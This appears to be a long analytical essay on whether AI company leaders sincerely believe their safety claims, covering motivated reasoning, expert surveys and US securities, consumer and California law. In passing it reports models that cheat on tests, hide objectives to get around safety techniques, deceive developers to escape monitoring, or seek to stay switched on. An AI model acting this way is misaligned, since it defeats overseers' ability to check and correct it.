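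Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* (2013) called the premise "somewhat flimsy", because people who were betting against housing had also bought mansions. Their purchases show that one rich person's house is a poor guide to his opinions. This matters less for averages over 400 people, since the comparison groups liked big houses too. A better objection is that bonuses sharply raised the managers' incomes during the boom. But the analysts' incomes rose as well, and the managers sold many of their boom-time purchases between 2007 and 2009, which suggests that they had expected the good years to last.

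So most of these managers probably believed in the market. Cheng says in Tuck School of Business' *What the Bankers Knew* that we should ask whether bankers "got caught up in the hype of the bubble". The study can't show that their pay caused the belief, since its tests don't separate the possible reasons for missing the bubble. It also only concerns beliefs about house prices in general. Lawsuits have uncovered emails in which people who issued mortgage investments called them garbage, but a trader could think that of a particular product and still expect prices across the country to hold up. Similarly, an AI researcher might know that this year's model cheats on its tests and still expect AI development to end well.

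Nobody can run the same test on AI executives, because an executive who foresees extinction can't protect himself by selling assets, as a banker who foresaw the crash could by selling his house.

### Why denial spreads

Cheng and colleagues mention a model by the economist Roland Bénabou that could explain how a whole industry misses the danger. In the model, wishful thinking is contagious. People dread bad news and can choose to ignore it, but they then make worse decisions. Whether ignoring it leaves them better off depends on what everyone else does.

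Suppose a project is in trouble. If an employee's colleagues face the facts, they will fix it and she will lose 2 units of well-being. If they ignore the facts, she will lose 10. Dreading a loss feels half as bad as the loss itself, so facing the truth means 1 unit of dread in the first case and 5 in the second. Looking away spares her the dread, but she then makes bad decisions of her own and loses 3. In a company of realists she faces the truth, because 1 is less than 3, but in a company of deniers she looks away, because 5 is more than 3. The same person with the same evidence comes to opposite conclusions in the two companies, and neither company has any tendency to change.

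Denial spreads in this model because other people's denial makes the truth worse. If someone's colleagues protected her by being reckless, she would have less to dread and more reason to face the truth. The AI race resembles the case where denial spreads, since a company that ignores a danger makes the future worse for its rivals as well as itself. An engineer who expects every other company to press on has little to gain by dwelling on the risk.

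It's harder to argue that AI companies are in denial about the danger itself, since Anthropic's Evan Hubinger announced the bad news in public, which people in collective denial don't usually do. If Anthropic's staff share an illusion, it more likely concerns what they can do about the danger.

### What each camp would like to be true

The model applies almost unchanged to those who reassure the public. Huang has a commercial interest in reassurance, he has to make the case constantly, and most of the harm from a mistake would fall on other people, later. If the evidence supported a risk of 10 per cent, a reward as strong as the one in the example would be enough to lower his estimate to the zero he announces, and he could believe it completely.

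Leaders who warn about AI both gain and lose from the fear they spread, but they have a much clearer interest in believing that their own company can manage the danger, because otherwise they would have to stop. The invented executive who builds AI to reduce the danger thought her company's entry would lower the chance of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 8, when it might raise it to 12. A bias of four percentage points, less than half the bias in the example above, would explain her mistake. She could be right about how dangerous AI is and still persuade herself that her company reduces the danger when it increases it.

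The most useful belief for a company like Anthropic is that AI safety is hard but a careful company can solve it. A careful company would be unnecessary if the problem were easy, and no better than a careless one if it were hopeless. Mowshowitz (2026) makes much the same point in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writing that Anthropic is great for people who think the problems are difficult but "within the range" of its approaches. He thinks things look grim for everyone if the problems go well beyond that range.

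In its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Anthropic also assesses its own progress towards five goals, one of which is that the technical problems of AI safety are solved. In the foreword, co-founder Daniela Amodei claims significant progress but adds, "I wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith." Admitting that readers have reason to doubt is better than expecting their trust, but it doesn't remove the bias. At the debating competitions, debaters persuaded themselves even though the bias was known in the debating community. The expert judges had predicted it, and even overestimated how much it would affect the debaters' view of the facts.

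Anthropic might believe too readily that it will have a useful lead over its rivals. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critic writing as CA23 (2026) infers from the company's behaviour that it plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, then use its lead to do alignment research. The plan works only if Anthropic has a lead, and CA23 expects one of less than a month. Anthropic hasn't stated its plan in these terms, so CA23 may have misread it. But a leader who wanted to keep building could be sincerely wrong about the size of a future lead, since nobody will know it for some time.

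People outside the companies have interests too. An organisation that exists to warn about AI would lose its donors and its purpose if the danger turned out to be small, and its staff spend their days preparing one side of the argument.

### Believers who joined

When people at an AI company share a belief, that doesn't prove the company changed anyone's mind. Unlike debaters, who don't choose their side, AI researchers choose their employer, and they may have joined because they already held the belief.

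The timing of Amodei's fear of AI suggests selection. He was worried years before Anthropic existed, so an interest in its share price can't have caused his worry, though it might have strengthened it since. He couldn't have believed that Anthropic makes the world safer before the company existed, so timing can't rule out that interest as the cause of this belief.

Selection can also produce mistakes without any bias. Suppose 100 people honestly estimate how much starting their own AI company would reduce the chance of catastrophe, and the true answer for each is zero. Some guess too high and some too low. If only the 20 most hopeful found companies, all 20 will have overestimated their effect, even though each weighed the evidence fairly and had not yet made any money from the company. Paying founders less wouldn't correct this error. To correct it, they would have to ask why so many equally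 thoughtful people had considered the same idea and decided against it.

The mix of people at a company changes as it grows. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company made up of true believers and people hoping to profit from its stock market listing, and how it is losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it. Some of the believers are effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a leading threat. A company worth a trillion dollars attracts applicants who would have ignored it when it was a small group of people worried about AI, so its employees could become less worried on average even if none of them changed their minds.

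In October 2026, Anthropic published *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey in which 91 per cent of its staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of US adults. More than half the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, while only 5 per cent of US workers thought so about theirs. The survey covered 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults in August 2026, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026).

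Money could explain the gap between Anthropic's staff and the public, since employees who own shares would like AI to be powerful. Selection could also explain it, because people who expect little from AI are unlikely to take the job. Sacher and his colleagues favour a third explanation, that the two groups have had different experiences of AI. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26 per cent say it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59 per cent of Anthropic's staff. Staff may know more about what AI can do, in which case the public is mistaken.

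In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong. This counts against the idea that Anthropic's employees believe whatever is pleasant, because staff who wanted to feel good about their jobs could have concluded that AI will do everybody's work and that everybody will be fine.

The survey would be more informative if it separated new employees from long-serving ones. Selection would explain expectations that people already held when they joined. If their expectations rise after they join, they are either learning something or adjusting their beliefs to suit their interests, and comparing employees who hold many shares with those who hold few would help to show which. The published findings cover what staff think AI will be able to do and what that will mean for work. They don't show how dangerous staff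 think it is, and people who expect powerful AI can disagree completely about that. Wiblin, who interviewed Pew Research Center's Eileen Yam in September 2025, describes a "night and day" gap between a wary American public and profoundly optimistic AI insiders.

### Doubters who haven't read the arguments

Even without financial incentives, experts could be optimistic because they don't know the case for worry. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how well they knew various concepts and whether they thought catastrophic risks were overstated. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) One concept was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Of the experts, 63 per cent had never heard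 of it or had heard only the name, and only 21 per cent knew it fairly well.

Experts who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for only about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. Of the experts who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

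Field suggests that some skepticism stems more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. But selection could produce the same pattern, because people who are already worried about AI are the ones who read about scalable oversight. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came through a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. Field also had the participants read a short passage, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and an ordinary news article, and their opinions hardly changed. If missing information were the main reason for doubt, supplying some of it should have reduced that doubt, though a few minutes' reading can supply only a little. The most worried respondents also knew slightly less than the others about practical machine learning.

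In Field's survey, experts in industry were the most inclined to call the risks overstated, averaging 3.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 1.57 for safety researchers. A financial interest in reassurance would produce that ordering, and O'Donovan's much larger survey found a similar tendency among company researchers. But fewer than 20 of Field's respondents worked in industry, and only about a tenth of the people he wrote to replied, so the difference between 3.57 and 3.27 could easily be chance.

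### From averages to one person

These studies all describe groups, and a real effect on a group can be of very little use in judging any one member. The gap on facts between the two sides at the debating competitions was about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers are spread. If the answers followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen debater would have only about a 57 per cent chance of giving an answer more favourable to his own side than a randomly chosen opponent's. Someone guessing a debater's side from his beliefs would be right only slightly more often than by chance.

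Executives may be more biased than debaters, since they argue the same case for years and get much richer if they win, or less biased, since they see evidence that nobody else sees. Nobody knows which, because no experiment has randomly assigned chief executives to companies.

In the model, the bias is the difference between π and x. Huang has stated his x publicly, but nobody knows π. Someone who thinks the evidence supports a risk of 20 per cent will call Huang's estimate of zero wishful thinking, while someone who thinks it supports zero will say that Amodei's 2023 estimate of 10 to 25 per cent came from a career spent among worried people. Each can point to a real incentive or selection effect, but they can settle which of them is right only by arguing about the risk from AI itself.

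## Does the law punish an insincere safety claim?

Three bodies of US law can apply to a safety claim. Securities law protects people who buy shares, consumer law protects people who buy products, and a California statute called SB 53 deals directly with statements about catastrophic AI risk. An executive who lies can be liable under all three, and under most of these rules so can one who sincerely believes what she says but never checked it.

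### Fraud and vague praise

The general rule against securities fraud is Rule 10b-5, which *ESG Securities Fraud* (2022) reprints. It forbids untrue statements of material fact, and half-truths that mislead by omitting one, in connection with buying or selling a security. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would care about it. The rule can apply to an interview or an essay as well as to an official filing.

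Since 1976 the Supreme Court has required anyone who sues under this rule to prove an intent to deceive. Lower courts generally also accept recklessness, which means ignoring a danger of misleading people that was too obvious to miss, but not ordinary carelessness. Huang's "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 wasn't fraud if he believed it, even if he was wrong. The same goes for Amodei's stated fear that AI agents could take over the internet.

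Vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, is also legally safe, because courts assume that no reasonable investor relies on it. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, quotes a letter in which Anthropic's founders tell prospective shareholders that the company is "deeply values-driven". A shareholder could hardly sue over that, since no test could prove it false. A company therefore takes less legal risk with a vague safety claim than with one that somebody could check, such as a claim that a filter stopped 95 of 100 attempts to get help with a biological weapon.

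### What "we believe" means in a prospectus

The law is stricter about the registration statement, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue over a false or misleading statement in it without proving intent to deceive. The leading case on opinions is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015).

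Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, said in its registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug makers, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued as well. The funds argued that the opinion was wrong and that one of Omnicare's lawyers had warned of a "heightened risk" of liability over a particular contract, but they didn't accuse anybody of lying.

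Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote the Court's opinion, illustrated the first half of the answer with an imaginary chief executive who says her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. If a rival brought out a sharper one last month, her statement is false, even if she hasn't heard about it. If she had said "I believe" they do, her statement would be true, because she does believe it. But if she knows a rival's are sharper, "I believe" is a false statement about what she believes, and buyers can sue over it.

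The Court made an exception for insincere claims that turn out to be true. If the executive thought her televisions were second best, but they were in fact the best, she isn't liable. So even the rule that comes closest to punishing insincerity applies only if the claim is also false.

A sincere statement can also mislead because of what it leaves out. Investors who read "we believe our conduct is lawful" expect the company to have asked a lawyer. If it asked nobody, or if its lawyers advised the opposite, the sentence misleads them. But a company doesn't have to report every doubt. Kagan wrote that it could leave out the misgivings of one junior lawyer whom six senior colleagues had overruled. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether Omnicare had broken the law.

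### The risks in Anthropic's filing

Section 11 applies to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. Ortutay counts 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), they run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Anthropic's would take about five hours to read.

Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people "within our organization" share this concern. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes a warning that Anthropic may become less able to measure how well aligned its models are, because the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives. The company adds that the whole insurance industry might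 be unable to cover a catastrophe. According to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, a 2026 report in The Straits Times, the company admitted in a September draft seen by Reuters that it wasn't clear what return its safety spending would bring.

These warnings are weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. Shareholders sue over risks that a company left out and have little reason to sue over one it needn't have mentioned, so a leader who privately thought extinction was a silly idea would still let the lawyers include it. Anthropic had a particular reason to include the warning because Hubinger, its head of alignment science, had already warned the public. The State of AI pointed out before the filing that if Anthropic played the danger down, he would be on record contradicting it. His seniority would make that contradiction harder to dismiss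 than the objection of a junior lawyer overruled by six colleagues.

Companies have some choice about how much to say. SpaceX, which owns xAI, filed under the same law and used about 38 pages for its risk factors, despite Musk's own warnings.

Other readers thought Anthropic had said too little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic says little about the risks to everyone else. The filing focuses on investors because securities law protects people who might lose money on the shares. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) notes that investors can buy a share of the gains but that no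 one can pay to escape the danger.

Damages also depend on the share price. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and they closed at $97.17 on the first day of trading, 19 November. Section 11 compensates buyers only for a fall below the offer price, so at $97.17 Anthropic would have owed no damages even for an outright lie in the filing. If a false claim about safeguards came to light and the price fell to $60 because of it, buyers could seek up to $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion if every share qualified.

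### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. It doesn't have to prove intent, because the ban exists to protect buyers, and a false claim harms them equally whether the seller lied or made a mistake. Under the agency's 1983 policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choice. A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before advertising it.

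Intent can matter again when the agency seeks money. For a first offence, it usually gets an order to stop. To win refunds after such an order, it generally has to show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported on 30 September that the agency was investigating both companies. Two weeks later an FTC spokesperson confirmed that it had subpoenaed them over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) summarises an Axios story in which an unnamed source said that each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials.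 The same source said that the agency planned to make top executives testify. Later in October, Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and had told Axios that people at other AI companies had received such demands.

An investigation doesn't show that either company deceived anyone. But the request for marketing materials suggests that the agency wants to compare what the companies told customers with what happened. In that comparison, a company's reassurances put it at more risk than its warnings do. A business that buys an AI agent because the seller called it secure can complain if the agent breaks into somebody's server. Its complaint would be weaker if it had bought the agent after being told that AI might kill everyone.

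### California's rule on catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, forbids the developer of a frontier model to make "any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models". The ban also covers statements about how the developer manages that risk and whether it follows its published safety framework, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. Only large developers have to publish such a framework, and Abrams (2025) gives the threshold as more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

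The law exempts statements "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances". The exemption requires both, so a speaker's sincere belief in an unreasonable statement is not enough. An official analysis for the California State Assembly lists this exemption among the late amendments to the bill.

Another amendment cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, which is about $1 million every eight minutes. The fine applies to each violation, and a public case by the state's attorney general would also hurt a company that sells itself as careful. Still, the fine alone wouldn't deter an executive who expected a false reassurance to win even one big customer.

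A false statement can also go unpunished because nobody notices it. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from an advocacy group, criticises the law for providing no way to verify that companies keep their commitments. Employees fill part of this gap. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law protects employees who report materially false or misleading statements about a large developer's framework, though the amendments removed protection for contractors. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, notes that developers must also report certain incidents to the state, including some in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. Officials can compare those reports with the company's public statements.

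It can be hard to tell a misleading statement from one that is merely less than candid. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had not yet doubled the pace of the company's research. This matched its central estimate but left out its doubts. To call the statement misleading under SB 53, the attorney general would have to show that a reasonable reader would have thought Anthropic was surer than it was, and that the difference was material. METR criticized the wording, but its criticism falls well short of showing this.

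### "Our safeguards are adequate"

Suppose a company writes "we believe our safeguards are adequate" in its prospectus, on its sales page and in its safety framework. Testers had already broken through the safeguards in 40 of 100 attempts, and after the shares go on sale, criminals break through them too. The executive who approved the sentence might have lied, knowing from the test results that the safeguards were poor. She might have deceived herself, reading the same results but deciding that the tests were unrealistic. Or she might have believed the sentence carelessly, without ever asking whether anyone had tested the safeguards.

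| Speaker | Fraud (Rule 10b-5) | Prospectus (Section 11) | FTC | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar | Liable, if investors can prove that she knew | Liable, because she didn't hold the belief | Liable | Liable |
| Self-deceiver | Liable only if ignoring the results was reckless | Liable for leaving out the results | Liable, for lack of a reasonable basis | Liable, because good faith alone isn't enough |
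| Careless believer | Probably not liable | Liable for leaving out that nobody had checked | Liable, for lack of a reasonable basis | Liable, because good faith alone isn't enough |

The table applies only if the sentence is specific enough to mislead someone. The company's lawyers would argue that "adequate" is puffery, and that argument would be more likely to succeed for the sales page than for the prospectus, where investors expect careful wording.

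Suppose an executive commissioned good tests, saw the safeguards hold in 98 of 100 attempts and made a safety claim on that basis, but the safeguards later failed through bad luck. She would not be liable for fraud, or under Section 11 or SB 53. The FTC could still order her company to stop making the claim if it misled customers, because good faith is no defence.

Of the four rules, only fraud law could make a case depend on whether an executive was lying or self-deceived, and private papers often don't show which. The other rules mostly avoid this problem because investigators can check what tests the company ran and what it did with the results. An executive may therefore lose a case under those rules despite being sincere, or win a fraud case despite having lied.

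### More accurate, or just quieter?

Omnicare argued that if companies could be liable for sincere opinions, they would stop giving them. The Court answered that sellers have strong reasons to keep giving opinions, and that a company can protect itself by disclosing the basis for its opinion or admitting how tentative it is. This answer is persuasive for reassurances, because a company that wants customers will keep calling its product safe, and fear of a lawsuit gives it a reason to test the product first.

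Warnings are different because an executive has less to gain from them and her lawyers can advise her to say nothing. A commenter under *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that silence in interviews and posts is probably the safest course under the law, especially for someone who disagrees with prevailing opinion. SB 53 limits this silence by requiring large developers to explain in their frameworks how they assess catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require Altman or Amodei to tell a journalist how worried he is.

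So far the leaders have kept talking about safety despite the legal risk. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and in September Amodei and Altman called for the industry to slow down. Amodei published his second essay on pacing 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when shareholders could already sue him over it. Nobody knows what either man would have said without the legal risk. Liability may have had more effect on the prospectus. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible in it, but it could equally have done so to sell shares.

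## How well do AI leaders understand government and politics?

An executive can believe her warning, test her product and satisfy her lawyers, and still misjudge what Congress will pass or what the Pentagon will tolerate. Most leaders of frontier AI companies come from science, engineering or business, but they now propose laws, agencies and international agreements, which other people spend their careers studying.

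### Experts outside their field

Herbert Simon, a political scientist who also helped to found AI research, developed the idea of bounded rationality in the 1940s and 1950s. He argued that nobody has enough information, time or brainpower to compare every option and pick the best, as decision-makers do in textbook economics. Instead, people search until they find an option that seems good enough, and they tend to look first among things they already know. An executive with a free hour to think about AI regulation might remember that airliners rarely crash, decide that AI needs something like the aviation regulator, and stop there. That's a reasonable use of an hour, but she still doesn't know how the regulator got its inspectors, its budget or its power to ground planes.

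Everyone's understanding is limited in this way, including a senator's understanding of neural networks. These limits do more harm when the person is confident. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne describes experts who pass judgement in a field where they lack the evidence or skill to judge well. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel prizes and then insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer.

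Ballantyne adds that many questions belong to several fields at once. Whether a government could safely block an AI model depends on how well engineers can test it, and also on agencies, courts and elections. Anyone who answers such a question alone is judging some part of it outside their expertise, so Ballantyne recommends less confidence and more collaboration.

A bad policy proposal can come from ignorance, but the company may also know exactly what a clause would do and want the advantage, or it may understand the politics and care about different things from its critics. Honest mistakes should hurt a company about as often as they help it, and the company should correct them once somebody explains. If the mistakes keep favouring the company, it is more likely to be acting strategically. If it holds its position even when doing so badly hurts its own interests, it probably disagrees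 with its critics about values. These tests are rough, since a clever lobbyist also backs down when caught and can therefore look like someone correcting an honest mistake.

### Bank supervisors and AI evaluators

The first step of Amodei's September plan is for every frontier AI company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help judge how well its models are aligned, including during training. The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones and to verify that everyone complies. Amodei says the steps needn't happen strictly in order and that some will be much harder than others.

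Amodei supports the first step with a precedent from banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. Dave Karpf, a George Washington University professor who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, thinks this precedent works against Amodei. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei believes what he is saying, but argues that supervisors sit in banks only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. A bank can't remove supervisors it finds troublesome, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators and could stop inviting them.

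Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator with the same skills earning $80,000 would eventually apply to Anthropic. If the evaluator earned $400,000, the money would probably come from people who had invested in the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

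Karpf exaggerates when he says that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. Just before the passage Karpf quotes, Amodei calls on governments to require the other companies to match Anthropic's commitment. He went further in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out five principles for legislation: embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace overall. He also reported that evaluators had started work at Anthropic and that a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the industry, though the recommendation isn't binding.

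The question about pay is harder to answer. In October Anthropic was showing lawmakers a draft bill that would let companies pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That condition stops a company from paying for a particular verdict, but the company could still choose a more lenient evaluator the next year, which is a familiar weakness of financial auditing.

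Little of this is due to ignorance. Amodei knew that only a law would bind his rivals. He seems to trust his own company more than a bank regulator would trust a bank, and that judgement is in his interest.

### Bad news on a Friday evening

On 24 October, two days before Anthropic filed to go public, Axios published complaints from lawmakers and officials in *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026). The article reports that Amodei attended a gathering with Trump in late September without disclosing that Anthropic's models had been involved in safety incidents affecting government websites. The company told US officials about the incidents on Thursday 8 October and published a blog post on Friday evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official said.

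Anthropic replies that it briefed the White House and the affected agencies once it had finished its reviews, and the industry says the government's process for reporting incidents isn't clear. This defence has some merit, because a company that reports facts it only half understands may have to retract them. But if the time limit for reporting starts only when the review ends, the company can take as long as it likes over the review. Anthropic's draft bill likewise gave evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent danger, counted from when they completed their assessment. Someone used to dealing with governments would probably have told officials in September that a review was under way, and given them the details later.

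The Friday post looks more calculated, since press officers have released bad news on Friday evenings for decades, but it also looks clumsy, because the tactic is well known in Washington. Curi reports that regulators can't decide whether such timing is "a feature or a bug", meaning a deliberate attempt to manage bad news before a stock market listing or the work of inexperienced teams. Regulators deal with these companies every week, so if they can't tell, outsiders should be cautious about their own guesses.

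Some of the other complaints are about values. Lawmakers told Axios that AI executives alternate between promising prosperity and predicting doom, sometimes in the same appearance, and the article advises chief executives to do less. Senator John Curtis, a Republican from Utah, said they were "tripping over their own shoelaces" trying to sell AI to the public. Doing less is good advice for an executive who wants to make AI popular, but one who thinks that AI might cause a catastrophe has a reason to say so even if she loses friends in the Senate. The politicians also have interests of their own. Curi notes that many Democrats see the industry's gaffes as an easy political win.

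### The bill that Amodei hadn't read

The draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, was a worse embarrassment. It would have let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The bill would also have overridden some state laws on AI, which is known as federal preemption.

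TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic's spokesperson at first defended these as "sensible policies". Within days the company promised changes. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes safety advocates as "viscerally angry". *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, and might make a dangerous release even harder to stop. To Hashim, it looks like business interests won out over safety.

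The threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries came from California's SB 53, which uses much the same figure to define a catastrophic risk. That precedent was a reasonable defence of the number, but a poor defence of the clause, because the draft used the number for a different purpose. SB 53 uses it to help decide which dangers a company has to assess and write about, while Anthropic's draft used it to decide when the government could act. Suppose testers expected a model to help criminals shut down hospital computers, killing 20 people and seriously injuring 20 more. If the damage stayed below $1 billion, the government couldn't have used the draft's power to keep the model off the market. Anyone who had worked on an election campaign would also have foreseen bad headlines about the threshold.

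Preemption was harder to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier position. In June the company had told Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, as Sunil (2026) reports in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*. Hardly anyone in the safety movement agreed that Anthropic's own bill was rigorous enough to qualify, though the company could argue that it was.

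Amodei gave his account in a post on X in December, which 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？阿莫迪发长文回应* (2026) prints in full in Chinese translation. He says some congressional offices had asked for Anthropic's policy framework in legal language, and he told his team to provide it so that the company would look serious. He concedes that the text shouldn't have looked like a finished bill and that its preemption clause was too broad. He takes responsibility for both mistakes and admits that he had never read the draft.

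Two years earlier, when California was considering SB 1047, a stricter safety bill, Anthropic had about 500 employees and Amodei spent hours a day on the bill for several weeks. By his account, he read it repeatedly, asked other companies what worried them, studied how regulation had worked in other industries, and wrote much of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments. So he was capable of catching a careless clause, but by 2026 he was running a far larger company and didn't look.

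Inattention explains why Amodei missed the clause, but not why the clause favoured Anthropic. He now says the text wasn't even a first draft of a complete proposal, though his spokesperson had said Congress should act on it. Both could be sincere if Amodei wasn't paying attention and the staff who wrote the bill included what an AI company would naturally want.

Amodei now wants federal rules mainly to set a minimum that states can add to. He may have learned from the backlash, or he may have been responding to the elections, which give Democrats control of both houses of Congress in January (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). He is also unsure whether Anthropic should draft legal text again, and suggests giving lawmakers an informal framework to use in their own bills. That would avoid another leaked bill, but *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, warns that principles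 alone seldom make useful legislation. The problems with Anthropic's bill were in details that a list of principles would leave out.

### OpenAI is precise about one thing

OpenAI has drawn a similar complaint from Alex Bores, a computer scientist and New York state legislator who sponsored the state's AI safety law. In Axios, Bores criticised a post by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, saying that the company's proposals were vague and that it ultimately wanted to stop states from regulating AI. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company has worked with both parties, the administration and state legislatures across the country.

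The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a close reading of OpenAI's June proposal, supports Bores. It finds that OpenAI specifies preemption far more fully than how to measure risks, where to set thresholds or who would do the assessing. Policymakers would have to build most of the parts that make the system work.

OpenAI may have been vague because nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks, whereas a lawyer can write a preemption clause in an afternoon. But OpenAI could have said that preemption would begin only once the measurements and assessors existed. It also has political experience, since Lehane worked in the Clinton White House. Saunders says in *AIPolitics 15* that The New York Times has reported that Lehane held back internal research on problems such as AI's environmental impact until OpenAI had solutions to offer with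 it. If that report, which rests on an inside source, is right, OpenAI thinks carefully about how it presents problems to the public, and strategy explains its vagueness better than ignorance does.

### A constitution with no other branches

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, studies how societies restrain powerful people and has helped Meta design outside oversight of its content moderation. In January 2026, Anthropic published a revised version of what it calls Claude's constitution, which states how the model should behave and why. In Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), Hall calls the document thoughtful but says it isn't a constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it and can rewrite it at any time.

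In Hall's view, a constitution makes people in power worse off if they abuse it. One way is to divide power, as the Roman Republic did between its consuls, senate and popular assemblies. Another is to give everyone a reason to keep to the agreement. Before 1688 English kings often changed the terms of their loans, so lenders charged them high interest. Afterwards the Crown needed Parliament's consent, Parliament had reason to keep funding the state, and both sides did better by keeping to the deal. Hall contrasts this with Frederick the Great of Prussia, who believed in religious tolerance and abolishing torture but left no institution that bound his successors. Anthropic's values could similarly be abandoned after a stock market listing or a change of leadership.

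Hall proposes an outside board of five to seven members whose only job would be to prevent AI from enabling a dictatorship, whether by a company, a government or the AI itself. The board would see safety evaluations and internal deliberations, and could delay a model's release by 90 days. He answers the objection that a company can't restrain itself alone by suggesting that Anthropic could promise to accept outside reviewers with the power to halt a release, on the condition that OpenAI and Google DeepMind do the same, as in arms control treaties.

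Anthropic's leaders were aware of the problem. They told Claude to resist illegitimate concentrations of power, including by Anthropic, and Amodei wrote that same week that ordinary corporate governance was unlikely to be adequate for governing AI companies. But they mostly tried to solve a political problem by training a model. Simon would have expected this from people whose expertise is in shaping how AI behaves.

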